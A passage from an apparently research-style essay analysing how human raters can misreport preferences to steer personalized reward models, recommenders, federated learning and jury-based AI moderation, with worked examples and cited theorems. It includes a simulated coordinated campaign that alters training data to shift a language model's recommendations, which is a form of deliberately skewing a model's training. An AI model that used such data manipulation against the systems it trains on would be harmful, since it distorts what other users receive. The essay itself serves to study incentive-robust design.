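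Suppose one of the N-raters reports 1.81 instead of 1. N's singular value rises to √(3 + 1.81²), or about 2.505, and the system keeps N. All four N-raters get N, and the nine P-raters still get P. The false report raises the number of people who get the answer they like from nine to thirteen and leaves nobody worse off.

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' terms, N was always on this rater's menu, but an honest report did not select it, so the method is not strategyproof. Adding more P-raters would not change this as long as the cutoff stays at 2.5, because N's strength depends only on the scores for N. A few raters can therefore determine what happens to their own feature, even in a very large pool.

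### When over-rating helps other people

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata prove more general results of this kind for recommender systems in the February 2026 version of *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*. In their main model, a majority and a minority of users like entirely different items, and the system keeps only the patterns in the ratings whose strength exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff represents the system's limited capacity to explore what people like. If it lies above the minority's strongest pattern and below the majority's weakest, and everyone rates honestly, the system gives every majority user their favorite item and every minority user a popular item they do not care for.

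In the example with thirteen raters, majority users can't rescue the niche item N by rating it above its true value to them, which is zero. Even if some P-raters gave N a 1, the strength of the weaker of the two patterns would never rise above 2.24. Ratings from people who also like P make N look like part of the P pattern, so they do little to establish N as a separate taste.

Majority users can help N's fans if the majority's tastes are spread out. Suppose there are 25 popular items, each with nine fans of its own, and the same four people who like only N. If one fan of each popular item also gives N a 0.5, the weakest pattern in the table has a singular value of about 2.65, and the system keeps all 26 patterns. N's fans then get N, and everyone else still gets their favorite, because they rated it 1 and N at most 0.5.

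Fedorova and colleagues give conditions that guarantee such a result. The niche item's fans must like nothing else, and the helpers must rate it lower than any majority user rates their own favorite, or some of them may start receiving it themselves. The remaining condition is

cutoff² < min(σ², mη² + S) − η√n × A

Here m is the number of helpers, η is the rating they give the niche item, and S is the sum of its fans' squared ratings. The majority's weakest singular value is σ, n is the number of popular items, and A is the highest total rating the helpers give any one popular item. In the example with 25 popular items, the right-hand side is 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, just above the squared cutoff of 6.25. The subtracted term is large when many helpers like the same popular item, which is why the nine P-raters could not help.

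When the conditions hold, the niche item's fans get what they want and nobody gets a worse recommendation than before. Minority users with other tastes gain nothing, and the system may show them the boosted item in place of a popular one. The platform also benefits if it values accurate recommendations or more activity. The helpers gain nothing themselves, so they have a reason to join in only if they care at least a little about the niche item's fans.

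Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign on data from Goodreads, a website where readers keep shelves of books. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 readers to pick two out of four young-adult books for each person. On 21,310 other readers, at least one of the two picks was right 98.8 percent of the time, largely because the model did well on popular books. It did much worse with ten niche authors, recommending them to their own readers between 7 and 58 percent of the time when the alternatives were by popular authors.

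The researchers then altered the training data to simulate a campaign joined by 80 percent of the readers of the 30 most popular books. Each participant added a new book by one of the ten authors to their shelf, along with interactions with older books by one, three or seven of the authors. When each participant added only one older book, the retrained model recommended the niche authors to their own readers at least 90 percent of the time. For Allan Stratton, the rate rose from 10 to 100 percent. The model's overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percent.

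These rates come from only 10 to 26 test readers per author, and few real campaigns could recruit 80 percent of mainstream readers. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work too, because the improvement was so large, but they didn't try many variations because of the cost of retraining.

Some people try to influence what others see. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 American users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to affect other people's feeds. Twenty had boosted content, 16 of them to promote particular sources they liked or supported, such as small creators. Twenty, including some of the same people, had avoided content. Eight of these wanted to stop content they considered harmful from spreading, and seven mentioned politics. The survey is small, and not all of this behavior is misreporting, since a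 person who likes a video to help its creator may also enjoy the video.

### Correcting for the average

The population average in newer reward models gives raters another reason to exaggerate. Suppose a system estimates how much detail each of ten people wants and writes its answers to match. Because feedback is noisy, the system pulls each estimate toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage, by adding 0.6 of the person's own report to 0.4 of the mean of all ten reports.

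One rater wants a detail level of 8, and the other nine want 3. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 3.5, and the unusual rater's estimate is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 6.2. Each extra point they report raises their estimate by 0.64, of which 0.6 comes directly and 0.04 through the mean. They can get the 8 they want by reporting about 10.8. This also moves the other nine raters' estimates from 3.2 to 3.3, slightly further from the 3 they want.

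If the others respond in kind, that harm disappears. Let t_i be the level that rater i wants and x_i the level they report, and write t̄ and x̄ for the means. Rater i is satisfied when

0.6x_i + 0.4x̄ = t_i

Averaging this equation over all ten raters gives x̄ = t̄, so the mean of the reports is still the true mean. Putting that back into the equation gives

x_i = t̄ + (t_i − t̄)/0.6

All ten raters exaggerate their distance from the mean by two-thirds, and each gets exactly what they want. Nobody can do better by changing their report, so this is an equilibrium. Raters do not need to know much to do this. If the unusual rater wrongly assumed that the others were honest, they would report 10.8 instead of 11 and still get about 7.9.

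The result depends on raters being free to report any number, and on a scale from 0 to 10 the unusual rater can't report 11.

| Situation | Unusual rater reports | Unusual rater gets | Each other rater reports | Each other rater gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 6.2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Only the unusual rater exaggerates | 10.8 | 8 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Everyone corrects for shrinkage | 11 | 8 | 2.67 | 3 |
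| Everyone corrects, but the scale ends at 10 | 10 | 7.4 | 2.71 | 3 |

With the ceiling, the mean of the reports falls from 3.5 to 3.44, and only the person furthest from the average misses their target. Comparisons of answers also have a ceiling, because a rater who already picks the more detailed answer every time cannot exaggerate further.

Noise can also spoil the result, depending on where it comes from. Suppose that tastes in a large population have a variance of 3, and people's impressions of their own tastes contain random errors with a variance of 2. The most accurate rule is then to keep 0.6 of each report, since 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6, and honest reports leave a mean squared error of 1.2. If everyone exaggerates by two-thirds, the rule only cancels the exaggeration, leaving the full error in people's impressions, and the mean squared error rises to 2. But if the noise enters only when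 people record their reports, as with slips of the finger, exaggerating does not magnify it. The mean squared error then falls to 0.72, and everyone does better than if they were all honest.

Raters who know that their impressions are unreliable may prefer not to counteract the shrinkage toward the population average, much as some raters may want the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point. Raters who know that their taste is unusual have less reason to accept the shrinkage, because the average is a poor guide to their preferences.

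Stronger shrinkage gives raters more reason to exaggerate but makes exaggeration less effective. If the system kept only 0.1 of each person's own report, the unusual rater would get 3.95 by being honest and only 4.33 by reporting 10. Personal deviations made no measurable difference in Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, so current reward models may be closer to this case than to the one in the table.

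### Exaggeration in a single shared model

Raters who all correct for shrinkage can all be satisfied, because each has their own estimate. If they shared one estimate, their exaggerations would conflict. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) studies that problem in federated learning, where several organizations train one model without handing over their data. Each organization, called a client, calculates a change that would make the model fit its own data better. It sends this change, called an update, to a central server, which averages the updates and applies the result to the model.

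A client whose data differ from everyone else's can gain by inflating its updates. In one of Chakarov and colleagues' examples, four clients train a model that consists of a single number. They want it to be 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the client that wants 2 cares three times as much as each of the others. Honest updates lead to 1.25. If the client that wants 0 triples its updates, the number drops to about 0.94. That client's loss from missing its target falls from 1.56 to 0.88, but the loss of the client that wants 2 doubles from 1.69 to 3.39, and the clients' total loss rises from 3.88 to 4.46.

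Chakarov and colleagues study a similar game in which many clients can all inflate what they send. They find that in equilibrium clients do inflate on average, and everyone ends up with a larger error than if all were honest. In the shrinkage example, by contrast, the exaggerations cancelled out.

Their remedy is a payment rule. At each step, a client pays

C × (squared size of its own update − average squared size of the others' updates)

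where C is a constant that the server chooses. Clients that send larger updates than the others pay, those that send smaller ones receive money, and the server keeps nothing. Chakarov and colleagues prove that if all the other clients are honest, a client's best strategy is close to honesty, and that it loses little by being completely honest. A larger C brings the best strategy closer to the truth.

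The researchers tested the rule by training models on images of handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare's text, with three clients per test, one of which inflated its updates. Once C was large enough, inflating updates no longer benefited the client. On the tweets, inflation brought only a marginal benefit even without payments. Inflation had less effect when the server took the median of the updates instead of the average.

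The proof covers clients that magnify their updates or add noise to them, but not clients that shrink them, even though the rule would reward shrinking. A client with unusual data may also have to pay even when it is honest, because its honest updates can be larger than everyone else's. Chakarov and colleagues' limit on what a client might pay rises as the clients' data differ more. Applied to raters, such a rule could in effect charge people for having unusual tastes.

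Raters also have less freedom than these clients because the developer computes the updates from the raters' comparisons, so a rater cannot triple an update. Raters can only choose more consistently than they really would or, in a system that pools comparisons, submit more comparisons.

### From recommenders to reward models

The proofs that misreporting can benefit a person when people share features come from research on recommender systems, and the proofs about inflated updates come from federated learning. For reward models with shared features, Park and colleagues' theorems concern how accurately the system learns from honest raters. The experiments on LoRe and its successor measure how well the models predict recorded choices, and treat those choices as truthful. None of these reward-model studies tests whether a strategic rater could get better answers by misreporting, so the recommender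 results are only a guide to what might happen.

Some differences between the systems could even reverse the conclusions. The recommender that Fedorova and colleagues model keeps every pattern above a cutoff, whereas developers who use LoRe or its successor choose the number of features in advance. Suppose the system in the thirteen-rater example had room for only one feature. An N-rater could get the system to keep N by reporting 2.5, which would raise the strength of N's pattern to 3.04, above P's 3. The system would then drop P, and the nine people who like P would all get N. The exaggeration, which previously hurt no one, would still help the same four people but would now hurt these nine.

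Reward models also start from a language model that already represents formality, length and many other qualities of a text. A rare taste may be a new combination of features that the reward model retains because other raters' ratings depend on them. In that case, nobody has to exaggerate the taste for the model to be able to represent it.

Comparisons also convey the strength of a preference less precisely than ratings do. An honest rater picks an answer 73 percent of the time if its advantage over its rival is worth 1 to them, and 86 percent of the time if it is worth 1.81. Over four comparisons, that is a difference of about half a choice. With so few comparisons, a rater can't control precisely how much they exaggerate, and the developer can't detect the exaggeration.

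Earlier work on recommenders is somewhat reassuring about how much false reports can distort what other people receive. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2018) consider sellers who use fake accounts to promote their own products. Many recommenders find users whose histories resemble a person's and predict that the person will like what those users liked. These systems are vulnerable to this manipulation because fake accounts can remain among a person's closest matches no matter how many products that person rates.

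Yan and Van Roy show that a class of methods they call linear is much more robust. A linear method's predictions are a mixture of what it would learn from the honest data alone and what it would learn from the fake data alone. As a person rates more products, it becomes clearer that the honest part describes them better, and the fake part loses its weight. If r is the share of the data that is fake, and n is the number of products the person has already rated, then

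average distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Distortion here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the fake data. The bound holds even if the manipulators work together and know all the honest ratings. In Yan and Van Roy's example, a system predicts 80 percent of ratings correctly without manipulation, and 10 percent of its data are fake. Once a person has rated 21 products, the system is still right at least 75 percent of the time. For a person with only four ratings, about as many examples as each PRISM rater supplied in Bose and colleagues' experiment, the same formula allows accuracy to fall by up to 11 percentage points.

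Yan and Van Roy note that methods based on principal components, which resemble shared features, behave almost like linear ones under certain assumptions. It is an open question whether LoRe and its successor satisfy those assumptions.

The bound also applies only to the average over many products, so the effect on any one product could still be large. A rater who wants to promote a particular kind of answer could succeed without changing the average much. In the Goodreads simulation, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model went from rarely recommending ten authors to recommending them to nearly all of their readers.

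## One reward model for each cluster of raters

Fitting one reward model to each cluster of like-minded raters also pools scarce data. But a rater whose taste differs from the rest of their cluster may have an incentive to misreport, either to pull the cluster's model toward their own taste or to change who is in the cluster.

### How the clusters form

Park and colleagues build their clusters on features learned from all raters. They look for the K reward models that maximize

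Σ (over raters) max (over models) log P(the rater's choices, given the model)

The inner maximum means that each rater counts only toward the model that best predicts their choices. Checking every possible grouping would take too long, so in practice the system alternates between two steps, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out for a similar method:

1. Assign each rater to the model that best predicts their choices.
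2. Refit each model to the comparisons of its own raters.

The loop stops when no rater changes cluster. *The Sign Estimator* then averages the K models into one, whereas Park and colleagues train a separate chatbot on each.

Park and colleagues prove a bound on how far these chatbots fall short of the best possible ones. As K increases, one part of the bound grows because the same data have to determine more models, while another part shrinks because the raters in each cluster are more alike. If only the first part mattered, halving the bound would take about sixteen times as many comparisons from each rater. With a personal set of weights for each rater, it would take about four times as many.

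*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop for machines such as powered exoskeletons, where regulation makes it costly to validate a separate policy for every user. Users label short stretches of movement as good or bad, and the company chooses K. A false label can't change the shared features, which come from the movements alone. It can still affect other clusters, because each user also counts, with a small weight called a leak, toward the models of clusters they don't belong to. The leak is meant to keep a model with only a few users from overfitting their labels.

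*CARD* (2026) instead assigns each user to the cluster whose center is nearest to a numerical summary of the user's history, so a user would have to change their history to change clusters. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) found that training with finer clusters worked better than training with a single cluster, and that assigning people to clusters at random removed the gain.

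The gains in accuracy from giving each cluster its own reward model can be small. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 raters, who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, into two clusters. The two clusters' models picked the preferred summary 53.2 and 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for a single model for everyone and 50 percent for random guessing.

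### Ana and Ben

Suppose twelve raters differ only in how many links to sources they want in an answer. Ten want none, Ana wants 4 and Ben wants 7. The system forms two clusters by picking the two centers that minimize the sum of squared distances between each rater's reported number and the center of that rater's cluster. Each center is the average of its cluster's reports, and the cluster's chatbot gives that number of links.

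If everyone is honest, Ana and Ben share a cluster centered at 5.5, and each is 1.5 away from what they want. If Ana reports 3, the center moves to 5 and her distance falls to 1. But if she reports 2.5, she exaggerates too much, and the system puts her with the ten raters at 0 because that gives a squared error of 5.7, compared with 10.1 for keeping her with Ben.

| Ana reports | Ana's cluster | Center | Ana's distance | Ben's distance |
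|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the truth) | With Ben | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | With Ben | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | With the ten | 0.23 | 3.77 | 0 |

The tipping point is about 2.98, so a report of 3 is close to the best Ana can do. She gains by hiding part of her taste, like the horror fan in Cen and colleagues' example. The categories in that example were fixed, but here her report also moves the center.

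Ben can also gain by misreporting. If Ana is honest and he reports 9, the center moves to 6.5, half a link from what he wants. But if Ana reports 3 while Ben reports 9, the system puts them in separate clusters. Ana ends up 3.73 links from what she wants and Ben 2 links from what he wants, so both do worse than if they had been honest.

The two-step loop adds another risk, because it can stop at a grouping that is not the best one. If Ana reports between about 2.3 and 3.7, the loop could stop with her in either cluster, depending on where it started. An honest report of 4 avoids this. Even if the loop first put her in the cluster with the ten, it would then move her to Ben's, because 4 is closer to his 7 than to the first cluster's center of 0.36.

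Replacing the average with a median would not solve the problem. A median stops Ben from pulling the center toward himself within a fixed cluster, but he can still gain by breaking the cluster up. Suppose the system minimizes total distance instead of squared distance and takes the lowest center when several are equally good. Honest reports then put centers at 0 and 4, which leaves Ben 3 away. If he reports 8.1, grouping Ana with the ten gives a smaller total distance, and Ben gets his own center at 8.1. He is now only 1.1 away, while Ana, who had exactly what she wanted, is 4 away.

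### Placing facilities when people may lie

Choosing K reward models is much like choosing where to build K libraries when people may lie about where they live. In this kind of problem, called a facility location game, each person reports a location, a rule places the libraries, and each person walks to the nearest one. Each person wants a short walk, while the planner wants to keep the total distance everyone walks small.

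In *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, Fotakis and Tzamos (2012) ask which rules are deterministic, strategyproof and bounded. A rule is bounded if its total distance never exceeds a fixed multiple of the smallest possible total. The multiple may depend on the number of people and facilities, but not on where people live.

One rule that fails this test places three facilities at the three leftmost different locations. With people at 0, 1, 2 and 1,000, the last person walks 998, while the best placement has a total distance of 1. The multiple grows as the last person lives further away. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location with Capacity Limits* (Walsh, 2020) lists this rule as strategyproof and anonymous (the result doesn't depend on who made which report). A planner who is willing to serve some people very badly can therefore achieve strategyproofness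 easily.

Fotakis and Tzamos prove that for two facilities on a line and at least five people, the only bounded rule that is deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof places the facilities at the two extreme reports. If the rule need not be anonymous, the only other possibility is one that always places a facility at the location of one particular person, the dictator.

The two-extremes rule is strategyproof because it places a facility exactly where each of the two outermost people lives. Anyone else can move a facility only by claiming to live beyond one of those two people, which moves that facility further away from them. In the example with Ana and Ben, the rule would place the models at 0 and 7. Ana would be 3 away from the nearer model, and she could not reduce that distance by lying.

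With n raters, the total distance under this rule can be up to n − 2 times the minimum, and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. Suppose one rater is at 0, ten are at 1 and one is at 100. The rule puts the models at 0 and 100, so the ten raters at 1 have a combined distance of 10. With the models at 1 and 100, the total would be 1. A developer following this rule would fit the two models to the raters at the extremes, however many raters agreed on a position in between.

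Fotakis and Tzamos prove that, with three or more facilities on a line and more people than facilities, no deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule is bounded. A bounded rule has to give a facility to anyone who claims to live far enough from everyone else, because that person's walk could otherwise be arbitrarily long. People who share a facility can exploit this, as Ben did when he broke away from Ana.

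The proof for three facilities uses four people, two of them close neighbors and the other two far from everyone else. Any bounded rule must make the neighbors share a facility. Fotakis and Tzamos show that if the rule is also strategyproof, then after certain moves it must give two near neighbors a facility each, which leaves only one for the other two people. Because the neighbors can be arbitrarily close together, the total distance can be arbitrarily many times the minimum.

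These impossibility results also cover least squares, because a rule that was bounded for squared distances would be bounded for plain distances too.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Raters' preferences have many dimensions. If a model has eight features, a rater's location is a list of eight weights, so the results for a line don't apply directly. Fotakis and Tzamos have one result beyond the line. If people live along three roads that meet at a junction, no deterministic strategyproof rule for two facilities is bounded, even with only three people and even if the rule has a dictator. Distances between lists of weights don't work like distances along roads, so the result doesn't settle the matter for reward models, but it gives no reason to expect extra dimensions to help.

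Noise matters more for Ana, because a developer has to estimate her location from a limited number of comparisons and her best lie is very close to the tipping point. Suppose the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If she is honest, her average distance is about 1.56. If she aims for 3, the estimate falls below the tipping point almost half the time, and her average distance rises to 2.44. The best she can do is aim for about 3.85, which gives an average of 1.54, only about 0.02 less than if she is honest. So when she has supplied little data, she has almost no incentive to lie.

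Finally, people in a facility location game walk to whichever facility is actually nearest, but Park and colleagues' system assigns raters to the model that best fits their reports. This makes overshooting worse for Ana. After reporting 2.5, she gets a chatbot that is 3.77 away, although Ben's is only 3 away.

### Ways around the impossibility

A planner can avoid the impossibility by choosing locations at random. Fotakis and Tzamos describe an earlier rule, called Proportional, that is strategyproof for two facilities wherever people live. Its expected total distance is at most four times the minimum. The rule places the first facility at a randomly chosen person's location. It then places the second at another person's location, chosen with probability proportional to that person's distance from the first. For Ana, Ben and the ten raters at 0, the expected total is 3.34, close to the minimum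 of 3.

The Proportional mechanism is not strategyproof for more than two facilities. It also places each facility at one person's location, as the two-extremes rule does. For reward models, that would mean fitting each model to a single rater's few comparisons, which clustering is meant to avoid.

Walsh also considers capacity limits, starting with two facilities that can each serve exactly half of the people. With people ordered along a line, one facility goes to the last person in the left half and the other to the first person in the right half. Walsh proves that this is the only anonymous, strategyproof rule whose outcome can never be improved for one person without hurting another. Its total distance is at most n/2 − 1 times the minimum possible under the limits, so with twelve raters the guarantee improves from 10 to 5. In the example, however, the rule would put both models at 0,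 and neither Ana nor Ben would get any links. With three or more facilities of equal size, all full and each serving at least two people, no rule has all three properties.

People also gain less from lying when the clusters are far apart. *Strategyproof Facility Location in Perturbation Stable Instances* (2021) studies cases in which the best clustering stays the same even when the distances change substantially. If the clustering is stable to a factor of at least five, a person who isn't at a cluster's center can break away from their cluster only by misreporting their location by more than the cluster's diameter. They can't gain from such a lie, because their new facility would be further away than the one they would get by reporting honestly.

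For example, suppose Ana and Ben were at 40 and 43 instead of 4 and 7, and the system used medians. Ben would have to report more than 80 to get his own center. That center would be more than 37 away from him, while the one he shares with Ana is only 3 away.

Real raters may not form such clear groups. The two clusters in Shashidhar and colleagues' test hardly improved on a single model, and Eldagla and colleagues' personal deviations added nothing on real data. A developer also has to rely on reports that may be false to judge whether clusters are far apart.

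### Letting people choose a finished model

A company could let people try all K chatbots and keep the one they like best, instead of assigning them to one. A newcomer would then have no reason to misreport, because the chatbots are finished and the newcomer's choice affects nobody else. This also protects an honest rater whom noise would have put in the wrong cluster.

Choice helps less for raters whose comparisons shape the models. Ana still gains by reporting 3, since that moves the center closer to her. Choice can even make lying more attractive, because a rater no longer has to use the model that their false reports produce.

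Suppose five raters want no links, five want 8, and Cleo wants 4. If everyone is honest, Cleo is grouped with one of the two sets of five and gets a chatbot that is 3.3 links away from what she wants. If she reports 22 instead, least-squares clustering puts her in a cluster of her own and merges the other ten into one centered at 4. If raters can choose their chatbot, she uses the other cluster's, which gives her the 4 links she wants, while the other ten are each 4 links away from what they want. If the company had instead assigned Cleo to the model that fit her reports, she would have received 22 links, and lying would not have helped her.

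Theorists call a rule imposing if it can stop people from using some of the facilities. Fotakis and Tzamos cite their earlier proof that an imposing version of Proportional is strategyproof for any number K of facilities, with an expected total distance of at most 4K times the minimum. A company could hold raters to the model that fits their reports and let everyone else choose. That would work only if raters couldn't open a second account, and honest raters assigned to the wrong model by mistake would have to use it.

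Free choice also does nothing about raters who want to influence what other people read. Most research on facility location assumes that people care only about the nearest facility. Deligkas, Lotfi and Voudouris (*Agent-Constrained Truthful Facility Location Games*, 2024) instead assume that people care about their total distance to all the facilities or their distance to the furthest one. Strategyproof rules with a bounded multiple then exist for any number of facilities, and for total distance the multiple is at most 2.

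These rules place all the facilities at or near the median person, which suits a town building a park and a library that everyone will use. Applied to the twelve raters, such a rule would put both models at 0. People who care about everyone's answers would have no reason to lie, but the two chatbots would be identical, so the clusters would be pointless.

### From a few models to one for each rater

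Once there are as many models as raters, each rater can have their own, and the argument for honesty under separate models applies. In the example with Ana and Ben, three models are enough, because the twelve raters have only three tastes.

When all raters have different tastes and there is one fewer model than raters, least squares makes only the closest two raters share a model. That model sits midway between them, so neither can gain more than half the gap between them by lying. Everyone else already has exactly what they want. Fotakis and Tzamos note that cases with one more person than facilities are among the hardest for deterministic rules, but their results concern the ratio between the total distance and the minimum, which can be huge even when both distances are small.

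With only a few models, clusters are large, so raters may be far from their cluster's center but have little influence over it. In a cluster of 1,000, a rater has to exaggerate by 500 links to move the average by half a link. Ana could move hers that far by exaggerating by one link because she shared her cluster with only one other person. The incentive to lie is therefore probably strongest in small clusters whose members still disagree.

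Kim and colleagues add a leak to stop such clusters from overfitting, and it also reduces each member's influence. In a least-squares version with a leak of 0.1, the ten raters at 0 together count as one extra member of Ana and Ben's cluster, so Ana's share of the average falls from a half to a third. But the center also moves from 5.5 to about 3.7, which leaves Ben 3.3 away from what he wants. Ana still has a reason to lie, but she now gains by reporting too high rather than too low. If she reports 5, the center moves to 4.

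## Combining personal reward models into one policy

A developer who has fitted a reward model to every rater may still need a single policy, for example when an AI system moderates an online community. People can also have to share a policy because separate ones cost too much. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes hospitals in one city, or departments of one company, that hire a provider to train a language model for them. They agree on most things and differ in emphasis, so a separate model for each would be wasteful.

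The developer could pool everyone's comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF. Freedman prefers to fit personal models first and combine them afterward, because people can then see and debate how the system weighs one person against another.

However, combining the models brings back the motive to misreport. Suppose the system picks the policy with the highest total reward. If one rater reports s and the others' reward functions are r₂ to r_k, it maximizes

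V(π, s) + V(π, r₂) + … + V(π, r_k)

The rater cares only about V(π, r), where r is their true reward function. With fully separate models, an honest report makes the system maximize that value. With a joint policy, an honest report gets the rater a compromise, and misreporting may move that compromise closer to what they want.

### A jury of reward models

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, a recent example from Freedman, is meant to keep an AI system aligned with a society's changing values without retraining it each time they change. It represents each rater with a personal mix of a few basic reward functions, whose weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's. A jury of these personal models then votes on proposed answers, which Freedman calls democratic filtering.

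Another step, jury adaptation, keeps the jury up to date. New people periodically answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer fits their weights without changing the basic functions, then adds the new models to the pool of jurors.

Freedman tested this on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose preferences were defined by weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted models ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the true rewards 86 to 91 percent of the time.

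These simulated people always compared answers according to their true rewards. Freedman mentions strategic voting only in a list of things to consider when choosing a voting rule. The security argument for the jury is that an AI system has a harder time learning to exploit one reward model's flaws when many different models vote. That argument does not cover a person who deliberately gives the jury a false model.

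The design does limit what such a person can do. New raters can't change the basic functions, and because jurors submit rankings, a rater who doubles all their weights gains no influence.

But a false ranking can still pay. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, in which the answer with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice, until one answer has a majority. Suppose 11 jurors decide what to do with an offensive post:

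| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Remove it | Add a warning | Leave it up |
| 3 | Add a warning | Leave it up | Remove it |
| 4 | Leave it up | Add a warning | Remove it |

If everyone is honest, the warning drops out first, and leaving the post up beats removal by seven votes to four. If one of the four jurors who want to remove the post ranks the warning first, removal drops out instead, and the warning beats leaving the post up by seven votes to four. That juror prefers a warning to leaving the post up, so they benefit from lying.

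In Freedman's system, the rater would have to tell this lie in advance. They compare answers to one set of questions, and the weights fitted to those comparisons determine their vote on every later question. A rater who overstates their liking for warnings will also vote for warnings in cases where removal could have won. This makes it hard to tailor a lie to a single decision, though a rater who expects the same kind of dispute to recur could still find lying worthwhile.

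Drawing juries at random doesn't remove the motive to misreport either. A rater's report affects decisions only when their model is on the jury, so their best report is the one that gets them the best results in those cases.

Freedman also proves a bound on how far a jury's values can be from the population's. The bound adds the average error in the jurors' fitted weights, the error from using a limited number of jurors, and the error from keeping jurors whose views are out of date. Only the direction of each juror's weights counts, and two directions are at most 2 apart, so one liar among 11 jurors can add no more than 0.18 to the first error. A small error in how well the jury represents the population can still change a decision, and one liar among 11 was enough to change the decision about the post.

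Raters who misreport have the most opportunity to change the result when votes are close, and mixed juries probably have more close votes. When Freedman drew 200 juries of 30 from all three centuries and asked them about marriage, the most common winner under instant-runoff voting won only 41 percent of the time. If the result depends that much on which jurors are drawn, a few false models could plausibly change it.

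### Appearing worse off under the maximin rule

Other systems combine the reward functions themselves instead of rankings. The maximin rule gives the most weight to whoever appears worst off. This seems a good way to protect minorities, but it also lets raters gain by appearing worse off than they are.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with two raters and two answers. Answer A has features (½, ½) and answer B has features (¾, 0). The first rater's true weights are (1, 0), so they care only about the first feature, and the second rater's are (½, ½). Multiplying weights by features gives the following payoffs:

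| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, true payoff | ½ | ¾ |
| Second rater, true payoff | ½ | ⅜ |
| First rater's payoff if they report (1, −1) | 0 | ¾ |

If both raters are honest, the lowest payoff is ½ under A and ⅜ under B, so the system gives A. If the first rater reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature, A appears to give them a payoff of 0, which becomes the lowest under A, so the system gives B. The first rater's true payoff rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to ⅜.

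The lie can look moderate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first rater would pick B over A in 56 percent of comparisons if honest and in 68 percent if reporting (1, −1).

The example assumes that the system always gives the same answer. If it can choose at random, its best response to the report (1, −1) is to give A three times in seven and B four times in seven, which leaves the first rater with about 0.64. But that rater can do better by understating how much they like B and reporting (½, −½). B then seems to give them only ⅜, the same as the second rater, and any chance of A would seem to make them even worse off, so the system gives B every time and the first rater gets the full ¾.

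Under a minimum rule, one rater can also outweigh any number of others. In an example from Park and colleagues, raters state how strongly they favor each of two answers as probabilities that sum to one. The system takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. One rater's true opinion is 60 percent for the first answer and 40 percent for the second, while everyone else's is 20 and 80. Honest reports produce a pooled opinion of 33 and 67. If the first rater reports 87 and 13 instead, the pooled opinion becomes 60 and 40, which matches that rater's true opinion regardless of how many other raters there are.

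### What one rater can cost everyone else

Maximizing total welfare doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the second rater's weights are (0, 1) instead. With honest reports, answer A has a total payoff of 1 and B has ¾, so the system gives A. If the first rater reports (1, −1), A's reported total drops to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so the system gives B. The first rater again gains ¼ by lying, and the second rater's payoff falls from ½ to 0.

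Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the damage can be almost total, even if only one rater lies and the system has unlimited data. In a version of their construction with 11 raters, ten care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1. The 11th cares only about wit, with a weight of 1, the largest the system allows. There are two possible answers. The first scores 0.9999 on accuracy and zero on everything else. The second scores 0.01 on wit and 0.99995 on a feature that no rater cares about, such as its number of semicolons.

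If every rater is honest, the accurate answer wins with a total value of 0.9999, against 0.01 for the second answer. If the 11th rater instead claims to care only about semicolons, with a weight of 1, the second answer's reported total rises to 0.99995 and it wins. That rater gains 0.01 by lying, but total welfare falls by 99 percent.

This construction depends on the other raters having mild preferences, so that one person can claim to care as much as ten people combined. A developer could prevent it by scaling everyone's weights to the same length. The accurate answer's total would then be about 10, so no single rater could overturn it. But scaling does not help with only two raters. In the example with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first rater can still get answer B by reporting (0.71, −0.71), which has the same length as their true weights.

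A method that ruled out all such lies could also greatly reduce the raters' total reward. In the worst case behind Kleine Buening and colleagues' 1/k limit, each of the k raters has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, worth almost 1 to each of them, so the best policy gives that answer, for a total of nearly k. Strategyproof rules can't reliably choose it, because they can only follow one rater, use a pair of answers fixed in advance, or mix such rules at random. Following one rater yields a total of about 1, and if there are enough possible answers, the fixed pair will probably not include the shared second choice. Learning each rater's rewards separately doesn't help, because the proof applies even when the system knows exactly what everyone reports.

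### Polarized rewards

Sun and colleagues study the incentive to misreport when training also penalizes departures from the original model. In their setup, each group reports a reward model and how many members the group has. The provider maximizes the groups' total reward, weighted by group size, minus the penalty. Rewards can't be negative, and the provider scales each group's rewards so that either the highest is 1 or they sum to 1.

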